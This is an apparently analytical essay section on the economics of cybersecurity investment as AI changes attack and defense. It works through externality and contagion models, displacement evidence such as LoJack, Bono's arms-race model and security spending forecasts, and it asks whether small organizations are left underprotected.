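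Persuading everyone may not be necessary, though. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies the smallest group whose investment would lead all the others to invest. Suppose the network just described has ten identical firms and protection costs $0.6 million per firm. Once seven have invested, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbors and is willing to pay up to $0.64 million, so it invests too. If AI cut the cost to $0.3 million, four firms would be enough to lead the rest to invest. A sponsor could then get all ten firms protected by paying for four instead of seven, for a total of $1.2 million instead of $4.2 million.

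Customers can also create this kind of momentum. Japan's economy ministry, METI, is preparing to rate companies' security from three to five stars so that buyers can check their suppliers. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) models a market in which unrated firms lose more business as the system spreads. Suppose a rating costs a supplier $50,000, reduces its expected losses by $20,000, and would protect $100,000 of profit if every buyer demanded it. The supplier should join once 30% of the market has adopted the system. The paper's simulations also show that subsidizing the lowest rating too heavily may lead firms to settle for it instead of aiming higher.

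### When there is no better equilibrium to reach

Nagaraj and Lee are less hopeful about coordination. They consider financial institutions whose AI agents deal with one another, so a compromised agent at one institution can lead to compromises at others. Each institution *i* chooses a level of prevention *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Prevention means removing an agent's dangerous powers in advance, for example by revoking its password to a payment system.

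They write the rates at which the institutions suffer compromises as

Λ = λ₀(*I* − *tA*ᵀ)⁻¹(**1** − *u*).

λ₀ is the basic rate of compromise, *A* records which institutions can infect which others, and *t* is the strength of contagion at each step. The inverse matrix adds up every route an infection can take, whether direct or through any number of intermediaries. For this sum to be finite, *t* times the largest eigenvalue of *A* must be less than 1. Each institution then minimizes its expected losses plus the cost of its prevention,

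*w*Λᵢ + (κ/2)*u*ᵢ²,

where *w* is the loss from a compromise and κ determines how quickly prevention becomes expensive.

Their theorem compares what each institution chooses with what would be best for all of them:

chosen *u*ᵢ = (*w*λ₀/κ)*M*ᵢᵢ

best *u*ᵢ = (*w*λ₀/κ)*z*ᵢ

If a formula gives more than 1, the answer is 1. *M*ᵢᵢ counts the institution itself and any infection that starts there and comes back. *z*ᵢ also counts infections that reach everyone else. The difference is the harm that the institution passes on to others and ignores.

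Suppose an AI provider can infect five banks, which cannot infect it or one another. Let *t* be 0.2 and *w*λ₀/κ be 0.3. The provider chooses a prevention level of 0.3, but the best level is 0.3 × (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.6. Each bank also chooses 0.3, which is the best level for a bank because it cannot infect anyone else. With ten banks, the provider's best level rises to 0.9, but it still chooses 0.3. The shortfall is concentrated at the best-connected institution, so a uniform rule would be poorly targeted.

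In this model, an institution's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so investment by enough firms won't lead the rest to invest, as it can in Kunreuther and Heal's model. A subsidy equal to the harm that each unit of prevention spares others would lead every institution to choose the level that is best for all of them together. Nagaraj and Lee therefore go too far, even on their own assumptions, when they conclude that only cutting the connections or requiring a minimum level of prevention would close the gap.

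The two models differ on coordination largely because they treat repeated losses differently. Nagaraj and Lee add up the expected losses from every route, so an institution gains just as much from prevention when its neighbors are careless as when they are careful. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a firm can be ruined only once, so prevention is worth less to it when a neighbor's failure could ruin it anyway. When breaches are rare, the chance of being ruined twice hardly matters, and adding up the losses is a good approximation. Coordination matters more when a neighbor's failure is both likely and ruinous.

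Nagaraj and Lee also make the strong assumptions that all institutions have the same losses and costs and that attackers don't change their targets in response to prevention. The numbers in their paper are illustrative, so the theorem shows where to expect underinvestment but not how large it is in any real financial system.

### How much a firm spends, and how much it should

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb built what became the standard model of how much a single firm should spend on security. A breach would cost the firm *L*, and without further spending it happens with probability *v*. If the firm spends *z*, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. The firm chooses *z* to maximize

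[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have extended the result to many other functions, but that it fails for some. The 37% is a ceiling, and the best amount may be much lower.

The original model counted only the firm's own losses. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended it to losses that fall on others. The calculation is the same, except that *L* now includes everyone's losses, which raises both the best level of spending and its ceiling. (Neither version allows for displacement, which Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, add to the model and which can make a firm's spending too high instead of too low.)

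Consider a function from one of Gordon and Loeb's families,

*S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1),

where α measures how productive the spending is. The best *z* then satisfies

α*z* + 1 = √(α*vL*).

Let *v* be 0.5 and α be 1, with money in units of $100,000. A firm that would lose $10 million in a breach has *L* = 100, so at the best level of spending α*z* + 1 is √50, or about 7.07. The firm should spend 6.07 units, or about $607,000. If the breach would also cost other people $30 million, counting their losses raises *L* to 400 and the best spending to about $1.31 million.

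Now suppose AI makes each dollar of security spending four times as productive, so that α is 4.

| | Firm's spending | Breach probability | Socially best spending | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $607,000 | 7.1% | $1.31 million | 3.5% |
| With AI | $329,000 | 3.5% | $682,000 | 1.8% |

The firm cuts its spending almost in half, and the probability of a breach also halves. The firm is now as safe as it ideally should have been before AI, so its smaller budget is not a sign of carelessness. Other people's expected losses also fall, from about $2.1 million to $1.1 million.

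But the firm still spends less than half of the socially best amount. That amount has changed because safety is now cheaper, and the firm's breach probability is still twice what it should be. In this model, the ratio between those probabilities depends only on how total losses compare with the firm's own, so better technology can't change it. AI does reduce the cost of the underinvestment. Before AI, the firm's choice costs society about $707,000 more than the best choice, counting security spending and everyone's expected losses. With AI, it costs about $354,000 more.

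Better tools can raise or lower a firm's security spending. If α were below 0.02 in this example, security would be too ineffective for the firm to buy any. Spending would rise to $1.25 million as α reached 0.08, then fall as the tools improved further. A security budget can therefore grow because tools have become worth buying or shrink because they have become very good, so the trend doesn't show whether the firm is spending enough.

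The example also assumes that AI improves security without creating new risks. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models firms that give more capable AI systems wider access to data and more authority to act because they have not yet built the controls to limit either. A breach then does more damage, and when potential losses are high enough, a firm should respond to better AI by deploying less of it. This applies to defensive AI too if it needs administrator access to repair the systems it protects. Choi finds that when breaches also harm outsiders, deploying less AI is better for society in a wider range of cases. A firm that ignores this harm may therefore deploy too much AI and spend too little on securing it.

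## Where private defense may be sufficient, excessive or misdirected

Economists expect firms to buy too little security because it often protects people who don't pay for it. But a firm may have enough at stake to buy all the protection worth having. And when attackers choose their targets, one firm's defenses can put others in more danger, so markets may buy too much defense or the wrong kind.

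### When the affected parties can bargain

In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Dourado (2012) calls it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure from an externality alone. He defines a market failure as a missed trade that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

Sometimes the people who benefit from someone else's activity pay for it. Economists used to cite beekeeping as a standard case of market failure, because bees pollinate nearby orchards and beekeepers were assumed to go unpaid for this. In 1973 the economist Steven Cheung, who had talked to beekeepers and farmers, reported that farmers routinely paid for pollination.

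Where such bargains are too difficult, a single business may both pay for the protection and gain from it. Ships at sea are hard to charge for a lighthouse, but a harbor that collects docking fees gains from a lighthouse that brings in more ships. Ronald Coase found that private builders put up most of the new lighthouses in 17th-century Britain. Similarly, a cloud company that runs the same open-source database for 10,000 customers can pay for an AI system to repair the database and recover the cost through its fees.

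Internet providers rely more on favors. Dourado cites interviews in which their security staff described asking contacts at other providers to deal with abuse, and handling their requests in return. A provider that ignored these requests risked being put on blacklists, which take time and staff to get off.

These arrangements work best when the parties are few and deal with one another repeatedly. The thousand firms that share a library in the earlier example may not know who the other users are. Dourado also thought websites could protect themselves cheaply from floods of traffic by moving to large hosts, as a Georgian newspaper did during Russia's 2008 invasion. But in 2016 teenagers disrupted large parts of the internet in North America using Mirai, malware that had taken over hundreds of thousands of webcams and other devices. Healey and colleagues note that the devices' owners might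 have prevented this by changing default passwords, or the makers by building in security. The victims could hardly have bargained with all those owners and makers.

### When the buyer's own stake is enough

Dourado's more interesting argument is that an externality can be large and still not matter. Suppose a firm can buy up to three layers of defense at $100,000 each:

| Layer | Saves the firm | Saves other people |
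|---|---|---|
| First | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Second | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Third | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The firm buys the first two layers, which give other people $1 million of protection for free. But subsidizing the third layer would be wasteful, because that layer costs $100,000 and saves everyone combined only $50,000. Economists call the benefit to others an inframarginal externality because it comes from protection the firm would buy anyway.

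Whether real security works this way depends on what additional spending would achieve. In the Gordon-Loeb model, every extra dollar makes a breach less likely, so more spending always benefits outsiders as well as the firm. Dourado's argument is stronger if firms have already taken all the useful precautions. He suspected that many owners of critical infrastructure had, since their critics gave few specific examples of worthwhile measures they were neglecting.

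AI weakens this argument. Mozilla's scan turned up 271 vulnerabilities, which is the kind of specific list that Dourado found missing. Such a list doesn't show that each repair is worth its cost, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody knows what to do next.

His evidence on spending is also weak. He relies partly on Powell's evidence from financial firms, 63% of which had raised their security budgets over the previous year, but rising budgets don't show that firms spend enough. He also cites an estimate from 2000 that security earned firms a lower return than their other technology investments. He reads this as a sign of overinvestment, but that would follow only if the returns included what other people gained.

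The firm's own stake may also be too small to justify every worthwhile precaution. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. An essay on Schneier's website says such a failure costs the company only a fraction of what it costs the global economy. Dourado's argument still holds if that fraction was enough to justify every worthwhile precaution. The essay suggests it wasn't, because being slow and careful reduces short-term profits.

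Dourado accepts that utilities may underinvest when regulators set their rates, but he would call this a government failure. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though customers are equally exposed either way.

### Problems as profit opportunities

Some economists defend the market by arguing that today's security problems are opportunities for entrepreneurs, and that the market should be judged by how quickly it corrects those problems.

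Software patching is a good example. In the 1990s many software makers ignored known flaws or fixed them slowly. Researchers began publishing the flaws, customers threatened to leave, and in 2003 Microsoft started releasing its patches on a fixed day each month. Shahzad, Shafiq and Liu calculated in 2012 that the share of flaws patched before public disclosure rose from 40% in 2005 to more than 85% in 2008–2011. (Part of this rise may reflect a change in researchers' habits, as more of them gave companies time to prepare a patch.)

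Security companies have also found a way to limit free-riding. In 2014 four of them founded the Cyber Threat Alliance, which required each member to contribute at least a thousand pieces of threat data a day. Members score one another's contributions, and a company with low scores can lose its good standing. The alliance had 36 members by 2023.

I would expect this process to work best when someone can charge for the solution.

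According to the same 2012 calculations, companies patched faster than nonprofit open-source projects, which have no sales to lose. Much of the pressure on Microsoft came from researchers who shared their findings freely on public mailing lists, so a public good helped correct the market. Even a timely patch doesn't protect customers who don't install it.

### Visible locks and hidden trackers

Displacement can make private spending too high. Suppose a criminal group has time for one attack. It has a 5% chance of stealing $10 million from a bank and a 30% chance of stealing $1 million from a clinic. It attacks the bank because it expects to gain $500,000 there and only $300,000 from the clinic.

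If the bank then cuts its risk to 2%, the group will attack the clinic instead. The bank saves $500,000 in expected losses, but the clinic now expects to lose $300,000, so their combined gain is only $200,000. If the new defense cost $400,000, the bank would still gain by buying it, but society would be $200,000 worse off.

This happens only if criminals can tell that the bank has become harder to rob. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car with nothing on the outside to reveal it. When the owner reports a theft, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. The average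 loss per theft was about $1,000 with LoJack and $4,000 without it.

Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it makes every car in the area a riskier target, not just its owner's. The company entered 12 American markets at different times between 1986 and 1994, and Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was present. They estimated that every three units installed there prevented one theft a year. Other crimes did not change appreciably, which suggests that neither a general fall in crime nor a switch to other crimes explains the result.

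By a rough calculation, the buyer keeps only about 6% of the total benefit. If three units prevent one $4,000 theft a year, each unit saves car owners in general about $1,333. If the buyer's own car has a 3% chance of being stolen, and the unit would reduce the loss by $3,000, that protection is worth $90 to the buyer. Ayres and Levitt estimated the buyer's share at less than 10%. They also found that an additional unit in a high-crime area had brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, and that insurance discounts were far too small to make up the difference between the buyer's benefit and society's.

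In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had the same device, because Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised this. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. But thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, probably because thieves wanted parts for those models. Displacement therefore cancelled about 18% of the reduction. The study found no clear shift to other models, though those estimates were imprecise.

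Visible protection still reduced thefts overall in Mexico, but it harmed some owners of unprotected cars. It is also easier to sell because it keeps thieves away from the buyer's own property. The same is probably true of defensive AI. A system that visibly blocks suspicious logins encourages attackers to target someone else. Hidden monitors and decoy computers are more like LoJack, especially if they help to identify the attackers, and a firm concerned only with its own security has less reason to buy them.

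### Networks in which attackers choose their targets

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) studies displacement when a breach can also spread. Each firm chooses *q*, the probability that it is immune. An attack starts at one firm and spreads through connected firms that are not immune.

If the attack starts at random, what a firm spends depends on how well others shield it, while the best amount depends on how well it shields others. Suppose a software supplier is connected to four customers, who are not connected to one another. Let the cost of protection be *q*² times the loss from one infection. Solving the model for this case gives:

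| | Supplier's immunity | Each customer's immunity | Expected infections | Infections plus protection costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm chooses for itself | 38% | 29% | 2.13 | 2.62 |
| Best for all five | 100% | 10% | 0.72 | 1.76 |

The customers spend too much on defense because the supplier doesn't spend enough. Most of any subsidy should go to the supplier, as with the AI provider and its banks.

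Now suppose the attacker sees everyone's defenses and picks the starting point. Let θ measure how costly it is for the attacker to concentrate on one target. For two connected firms with the same *q*, a small increase in one firm's *q* is worth

to that firm: (1 − *q*/2) + *q*(1 − *q*)/(4θ)

to both firms: (1 − *q*/2) + (1 − *q*)/2.

The first term, the same in both lines, is the firm's direct gain from being immune more often. The last term in the firm's own calculation is its gain from diverting the attack to its neighbor. In the joint calculation, the neighbor's equal loss cancels this gain, and the last term is instead the neighbor's gain from less contagion. The firms overinvest when θ is less than *q*/2, because each then gains more from diverting the attack than its neighbor gains from less contagion.

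In the paper's two-firm example, each firm chooses a 66% chance of immunity when 63% would be best. (The attack cost stated in the paper gives about 71% instead of 66%, so the overinvestment is larger.) For networks in which every firm has the same position, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that firms underinvest when θ is at least 1 and, under some further conditions, overinvest when θ is low enough.

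AI could make displacement worse or reduce it. If AI helps attackers study thousands of potential victims, θ falls and displacement worsens. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Cormac Herley's earlier conclusion that attackers already choose targets where a break-in is likely to be profitable. But the model allows only one starting point. If AI makes attacks so cheap that criminals can attack everyone at once, they no longer have to choose, and one firm's defenses no longer divert them to other targets.

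### Bono's model of an AI arms race

Bono lets both sides use AI. His model starts with a single attack surface, meaning one way into an organization, such as its email. The probability of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ*ds*)].

*q*₀ is the probability before either side uses AI, *d* is the amount of AI the defender deploys, and *s* measures the signals it has to work with. The attacker's AI has two effects. It raises *h*, the strength of attacks, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defense. Suppose *q*₀ is 20%, *d* is 4 and *s* is 1:

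| Who uses AI | *h* | δ | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side (*d* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Only the defender | 1 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Both, with stronger attacks only | 2 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Both, with stronger attacks and eroded defenses | 2 | 0.5 | 14.3% |

Bono calls this erosion the adversarial discount. It means that deploying more defensive AI can at first encourage attackers to invest more, because they have more to gain by learning to defeat it.

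Most organizations have many attack surfaces, and limited capacity spread over *N* of them leaves *s*/*N*^ρ for each, as explained earlier. Correlating signals can make up for this. A strange login is more alarming if the same employee has just opened a suspicious email. If γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a signal on one surface helps on the others, each surface effectively gets

(*s*/*N*^ρ)[1 + γ(*N* − 1)].

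Bono then compares the effect of the attacker's first unit of AI with that of the defender's:

*R*₀ = α*N*^ρ / (δ₀*s*[1 + γ(*N* − 1)]).

Here α is how much the attacker's first unit strengthens attacks, and δ₀ is the value of δ before any erosion. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. With ten surfaces, ρ = 1, α = 5, δ₀ = 1 and *s* = 10, the ratio is 5 without correlation, 0.91 when γ is 0.5, and 0.5 when γ is 1. With full correlation, adding surfaces no longer helps the attacker.

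Full correlation is a demanding assumption, since it means an email alert is as useful for protecting the payroll system as the payroll system's own alerts. The model also leaves out the cost of achieving full correlation. Bono notes that when attackers come in through a compromised supplier, correlation can help only with what they do after getting in.

A company can correlate its own signals, but detecting a campaign against many companies takes data from all of them. Bono conjectures that firms buy too much private defense, which diverts attackers to others, and too little shared detection. His formal model has only one defender, so it can't show what many defenders would choose. He bases the claim about private defense on the same targeting logic that Acemoglu and colleagues use, and he argues for the claim about shared detection by analogy.

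He also goes too far in calling private defense zero-sum. In the bank example, expected losses fell by $200,000 even after the attack moved to the clinic, and in Mexico about four-fifths of the reduction in thefts was not offset by displacement.

### How thin the evidence is

Healey and colleagues complain in the online publication Lawfare that the literature on cyber market failures consists mostly of "anecdotes and examples". They contrast this with antitrust, where the US government generally does legal and economic analysis before it blocks a merger. They quote Harry Coker, then the national cyber director, who said there was little understanding of the gap between the risks businesses have reason to reduce and the risks society wants reduced. The models above can calculate that gap, but only from assumed losses.

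Healey and colleagues still believe that markets fail. One of their examples is the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to emergency declarations in 17 states. As with NotPetya, the harm alone doesn't show which precautions would have been worth their cost. They want regulators to identify and give evidence of the specific market failure behind each new rule, and government economists to study each sector separately. They suspect that regulation has gone too far in some sectors, while water may need updated rules and perhaps federal money.

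Neither side has much evidence, so much depends on who has to prove their case. Dourado puts the burden on people who want the government to intervene, because bad regulation has costs too. That is reasonable for an expensive rule that binds every firm, but less persuasive for a grant to repair one widely used software library, where a mistake would waste little more than the grant.

### Which defenses the objections reach

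The objections apply most clearly to AI that a large firm buys to guard its own network. A bank that bears most of its own losses may already buy enough, and some of what it buys may divert attackers to weaker targets. Self-interest is much less likely to lead to enough spending by small firms and utilities whose customers would suffer most of the damage. Displaced attacks may also hit those organizations.

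Neither objection applies much to repairs to shared open-source code. Few users have enough at stake to pay for a repair on their own, although a cloud company might. A repair protects everyone who installs it, so none of them gains an advantage over the others. Attackers may still turn to people who haven't installed it, or to different software.

The Cyber Threat Alliance shows that a club for shared detection can make its members contribute, but such a club may also divert attacks to organizations outside it. Wider membership reduces this problem, and so does using the shared data to catch attackers.

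Displacement is not a concern for AI that detects natural outbreaks, because detecting a virus in one city doesn't divert it to less protected ones. That city's early warning also helps other cities at no charge.

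## What the growing market for AI security tools covers and leaves out

Powell and Dourado both treated rising security budgets as a sign that firms look after themselves. Spending has kept growing since they wrote, and AI products now account for much of the growth. This should ease concern that the market supplies too little AI-enabled defense only if the money buys additional protection and that protection reaches the organizations that lack it.

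### What the spending figures count

Many of the most widely quoted figures come from Gartner, a research firm that forecasts technology sales. Its September 2026 forecast put worldwide security spending at $247.5 billion in 2026 and $276.1 billion in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*. A year earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast $240 billion for 2026. The total covers security software, services and network security, so it leaves out what organizations pay their own security staff. Forecasters also disagree about the market's size, and the blog puts the gap between Gartner's total for 2027 and that of a rival firm, IDC, at $86 billion.

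Gartner also forecasts that the market for "securing AI" will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. According to *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026), this market covers tools that protect AI models, AI applications and a company's own use of AI, but excludes security products that use AI to detect or respond to threats. For example, it includes a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from revealing account details, but not an AI system that searches the bank's network for intruders. The $4.8 billion therefore does not measure the market for AI-enabled defense, which is many times larger.

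| Worldwide spending | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All information security | $247.5 billion | $372.8 billion |
| Security products that use AI | $49 billion | $204 billion |
| Tools for securing AI | $2.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

Gartner (2026) also publishes a line called "AI Cybersecurity", which rises from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026 and $86 billion in 2027. Gartner's release doesn't define the line, but it probably combines the table's last two rows, because their sum is close to the line's 2026 figure.

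These forecasts imply that spending on security products that use AI will grow by $155 billion between 2026 and 2030 while all security spending grows by $125 billion, so the rest of the market would have to shrink. Software Strategies Blog describes the growth as "existing budgets redirecting toward AI-native capabilities" rather than a new category of spending. For example, if a company replaces an old intrusion detector with an AI one at the same price, AI spending rises but total spending does not.

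The company may still be safer if the new detector is better, but buyers report mixed results. In Gartner's research on 13 uses of AI in security, described in the same blog, only 39% of security chiefs reported a significant return, and 55% said that vendors' exaggerated promises had forced them into costly rework. Some of the growth in spending also comes from higher prices, which don't make buyers any safer. Gartner expects sales of firewall equipment to rise 16% in 2026, partly because memory chips have become more expensive and vendors are passing on the cost.

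Investors' money is even less closely tied to protection. Tarre reports that startups are crowding into parts of the market for securing AI, and that Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many of them. Venture funding pays for products that customers may not want later. Takeovers can involve huge sums without adding any protection. For example, the $6.3 billion that the security company Proofpoint agreed to pay for its rival Varonis would go to Varonis's owners.

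### A boom in which the typical budget did not grow

In September 2026, the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published a benchmark of American security budgets. IANS interviewed 500 security executives, according to *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026), and 69% included AI among their priorities for additional spending, more than chose anything else.

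Most security budgets did not grow. Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, reports that 45% stayed flat and another 10% fell. Average growth was 5%, up from 4% in 2025, but median growth was zero for the second year. Software's share of the average budget rose from 29% to 35%, while the share for staff fell from 39% to 37%.

This is compatible with Gartner's figures. Suppose one company raises its security budget from $100 million to $115 million, while nine others keep theirs at $1 million each. Total spending rises by about 14%, but the median company spends no more than before. Big spenders dominate Gartner's total, whereas the IANS median gives each organization equal weight. The two figures also cover different countries and purchases. In 38% of the organizations IANS studied, the money for AI comes from IT, data or innovation budgets,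 so a security budget can stay flat while the company buys more AI.

The averages also differ by type of owner:

| Type of organization | Average growth in security budget, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Backed by venture capital | 14% |
| Backed by private equity | 10% |
| Government | 1% |
| Nonprofit | 1% |

Inflation is much above 1%, so the typical government or nonprofit budget buys less than it did a year ago. The survey probably overstates how well off such organizations are, because a town or small water utility without a security executive could not have taken part.

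Among executives whose budgets had shrunk, 78% cited company-wide cost-cutting. The IANS report concludes that ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth. In the Gordon-Loeb model, how much a firm should spend on security depends on what it could lose and how well the defenses work, not directly on its profits. A growing company usually has more to lose, so some link between its finances and its security budget is sensible. But a hospital's patient records are just as valuable to thieves in a year when the hospital runs a deficit.

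Other surveys are more optimistic. SecurityBrief UK reports that 95% of the 750 IT decision-makers in one survey planned to increase their security budgets in 2026. But Exabeam, which sells security software, commissioned that survey, and plans don't reliably predict budgets. In the IANS benchmark, 64% of executives expect an increase in 2027, but only 45% got one in 2026. In the Exabeam survey, 44% also said AI would be the first thing they cut if money became tight.

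Security spending can rise and still fall further short of what is needed if the danger grows faster. The Datatech Times' *CIRA survey* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Canadian organizations raised their security spending in 2026, but fewer than before considered their budgets adequate.

### How protection reaches people who do not buy it

The best argument for the market is that small organizations may not need to buy much. A dentist's office gets much of its security from the companies that make its browser and operating system and run its email. If those companies use AI to improve their products, the office benefits without hiring anyone or knowing about it.

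*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes that following the best security practices is critical to the business of many large technology companies. Government hackers often attack them, and a single break-in can affect millions or billions of users. Some of these companies also look for flaws in other people's software. For example, Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before release.

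Economists say that a platform internalizes a benefit when it gets to keep it, for instance because safer customers pay higher fees or are less likely to leave. Let *s* be the share of its customers' savings that a platform can keep. With *n* customers who each save *b*, it gains from a repair that costs *C* whenever

*s* × *n* × *b* > *C*.

In the earlier library example, a $500,000 repair would save a thousand firms $2,000 each. If one cloud company served all of them, it would need to keep only a quarter of the savings to make the repair worthwhile. If it served only 300 of them, it would need to keep 83%, which is much less likely. Size therefore helps solve the free-rider problem, but it also makes many customers depend on one supplier.

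*Uplifted Attackers* acknowledges that even the best-defended companies ignore some of the harm breaches do to society. In 2023, attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft, and a US government review put part of the blame on an "inadequate" security culture. Microsoft surely had a great deal to lose from a breach, but that did not ensure adequate security.

Falling prices could extend protection further. *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Kianpour, 2024) analyzes whether AI defense gets cheaper as organizations deploy more of it. That depends on the elasticity of scale, ε. In the simplest case, doubling all inputs multiplies protection by 2^ε. If ε is 1.2, protection rises by a factor of 2.3 and its cost per unit falls by 13%. If ε is 0.8, protection rises by a factor of only 1.7 and its cost per unit rises by 15%.

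Protecting additional organizations with AI may add little cost, because software is cheap to copy and one system can scan many networks. But Kianpour points out that in the American defense industry, each new setting can require customized tools, trained staff and proof that the system meets security standards, all of which add costs. His analysis is theoretical and contains no prices, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

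For customers to benefit, vendors also have to pass on their lower costs. Software Strategies Blog compared 17 publicly traded security vendors and found that three of them received 61% of the group's additional revenue in the latest quarter, although an acquisition inflates that figure. The blog expects the largest platforms to gain more power over prices, in which case they may keep part of what AI saves them. Small customers are the least able to bargain.

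### What built-in protection cannot reach

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how a good software fix can fail to reach the people who need it. The malicious program encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, including some in British hospitals, and demanded a ransom. According to *Uplifted Attackers*, the attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, although the attackers collected only about $250,000. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many of its customers had not installed it.

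Many organizations also run software that no platform covers. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source package it used to build web applications. Its staff began patching at once and within days thought they had finished, but they missed an application in an old part of the company's systems. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed the breach at the end of July.

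An audit years before the breach told Equifax to automate its patching and make a full list of its machines and software. Equifax did neither, even though it had an IT department, a security executive and plenty of money. Organizations can therefore be late to adopt defenses for reasons other than a lack of money. A discount on AI tools would not have helped Equifax much, because it had already failed to act on advice that was cheap to follow.

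*Uplifted Attackers* cites British government figures to show how common such trailing-edge organizations are. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given their staff any security training in the past year. These percentages probably exaggerate the danger, because most British businesses are tiny, and a shop whose only laptop updates itself doesn't need a policy. But they are worrying for any business that runs its own servers.

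The paper concedes that neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble, since attackers had too few skilled people to bother with most targets. Suppose an attack on a small clinic takes $5,000 worth of expert time and has a 5% chance of extracting $40,000. The expected gain is only $2,000, so a profit-seeking criminal leaves the clinic alone, and the clinic can get by without an $8,000 monitoring service. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $500, attacking the clinic becomes profitable. If a successful attack would cost the clinic $200,000, one attempt a year means an expected annual loss of $10,000, and the clinic should buy the service.

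A purely self-interested clinic would therefore respond to AI by spending more, but it might do so too late. The paper reports that companies generally raise their security spending sharply after attackers have succeeded, and it predicts that many will again wait until then. It also cites a 2014 healthcare study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that voluntary investment made in advance was the best predictor of good security.

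### Who lacks the money and staff

Small utilities, hospitals and local governments face a harder problem than Equifax did. *Uplifted Attackers* quotes the researcher Andrew Lohn's observation that small organizations, which often include providers of critical infrastructure, have too little money for cyber defense. The IANS figures suggest the same is true of governments and nonprofits, which include many American hospitals. The exodus of members from MS-ISAC after it began charging fees is partial evidence of the same shortage.

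Staff may be scarcer than software. Software Strategies Blog reports Gartner's finding that half of security chiefs strongly agree that employee resistance or a lack of skills has slowed their adoption of AI. Their organizations are large enough to have a security chief. In a town where one person looks after all the computers, even ten well-explained warnings a day from an AI monitor may be more than that person can handle.

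In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for CSIS, Surnow predicts that the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks may fall on small companies and on companies outside the United States. Criminals who want large ransoms prefer rich targets. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, for example, paid $19 million in 2026. But rich targets can also afford the best defenses and are more likely to get access to the best models. For the first two months after Mythos's release, Anthropic gave only about fifty organizations access, and when it expanded the program to about 200, most of the places still went to large multinationals. Surnow adds that small firms might be unable to afford the computing or staff to run a similar model even if one became available to everyone.

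This is a forecast, and the history of ransomware that Surnow describes could equally suggest that big companies will lose the most money. Who is hit hardest largely depends on whether losses are measured in dollars or relative to a firm's size, since a $500,000 loss that a multinational would barely notice may bankrupt a small manufacturer. Surnow expects markets to become more concentrated because customers will have fewer companies to choose from if many small firms fail or give up on businesses that involve personal data.

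Access can widen quickly, so the cost of running the tools may be the more lasting obstacle. Surnow's proposal addresses both access and cost by having an AI company or a trusted third party scan small customers' networks for a fee, without giving them the model. Similar services are already on the market. Gartner expects customers to spend $12.6 billion in 2027 on managed detection and response, a kind of managed security service that also helps stop attacks. Such services spread the cost of experts over many clients and could suit a small hospital well. The hospital would still have to pay the fee, and someone would have to replace the old equipment that the scan identifies.

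Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that big companies have significantly raised their planned spending on AI that detects vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how employees use AI. If this continues, the gap between the best and worst defended organizations may widen even as everyone's tools improve. Gifts and public programs may fill part of the gap, but the market still has not served the organizations that depend on them.

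### Data that would separate high demand from sufficient supply

Gartner's totals show which products customers buy, but not how many small water utilities have working defenses. A useful measure of coverage would list organizations by type and size, along with the number of people who depend on them. It would also distinguish between owning a tool and using it, because a county that has bought an AI monitor but has nobody to read its alerts at night is only partly covered.

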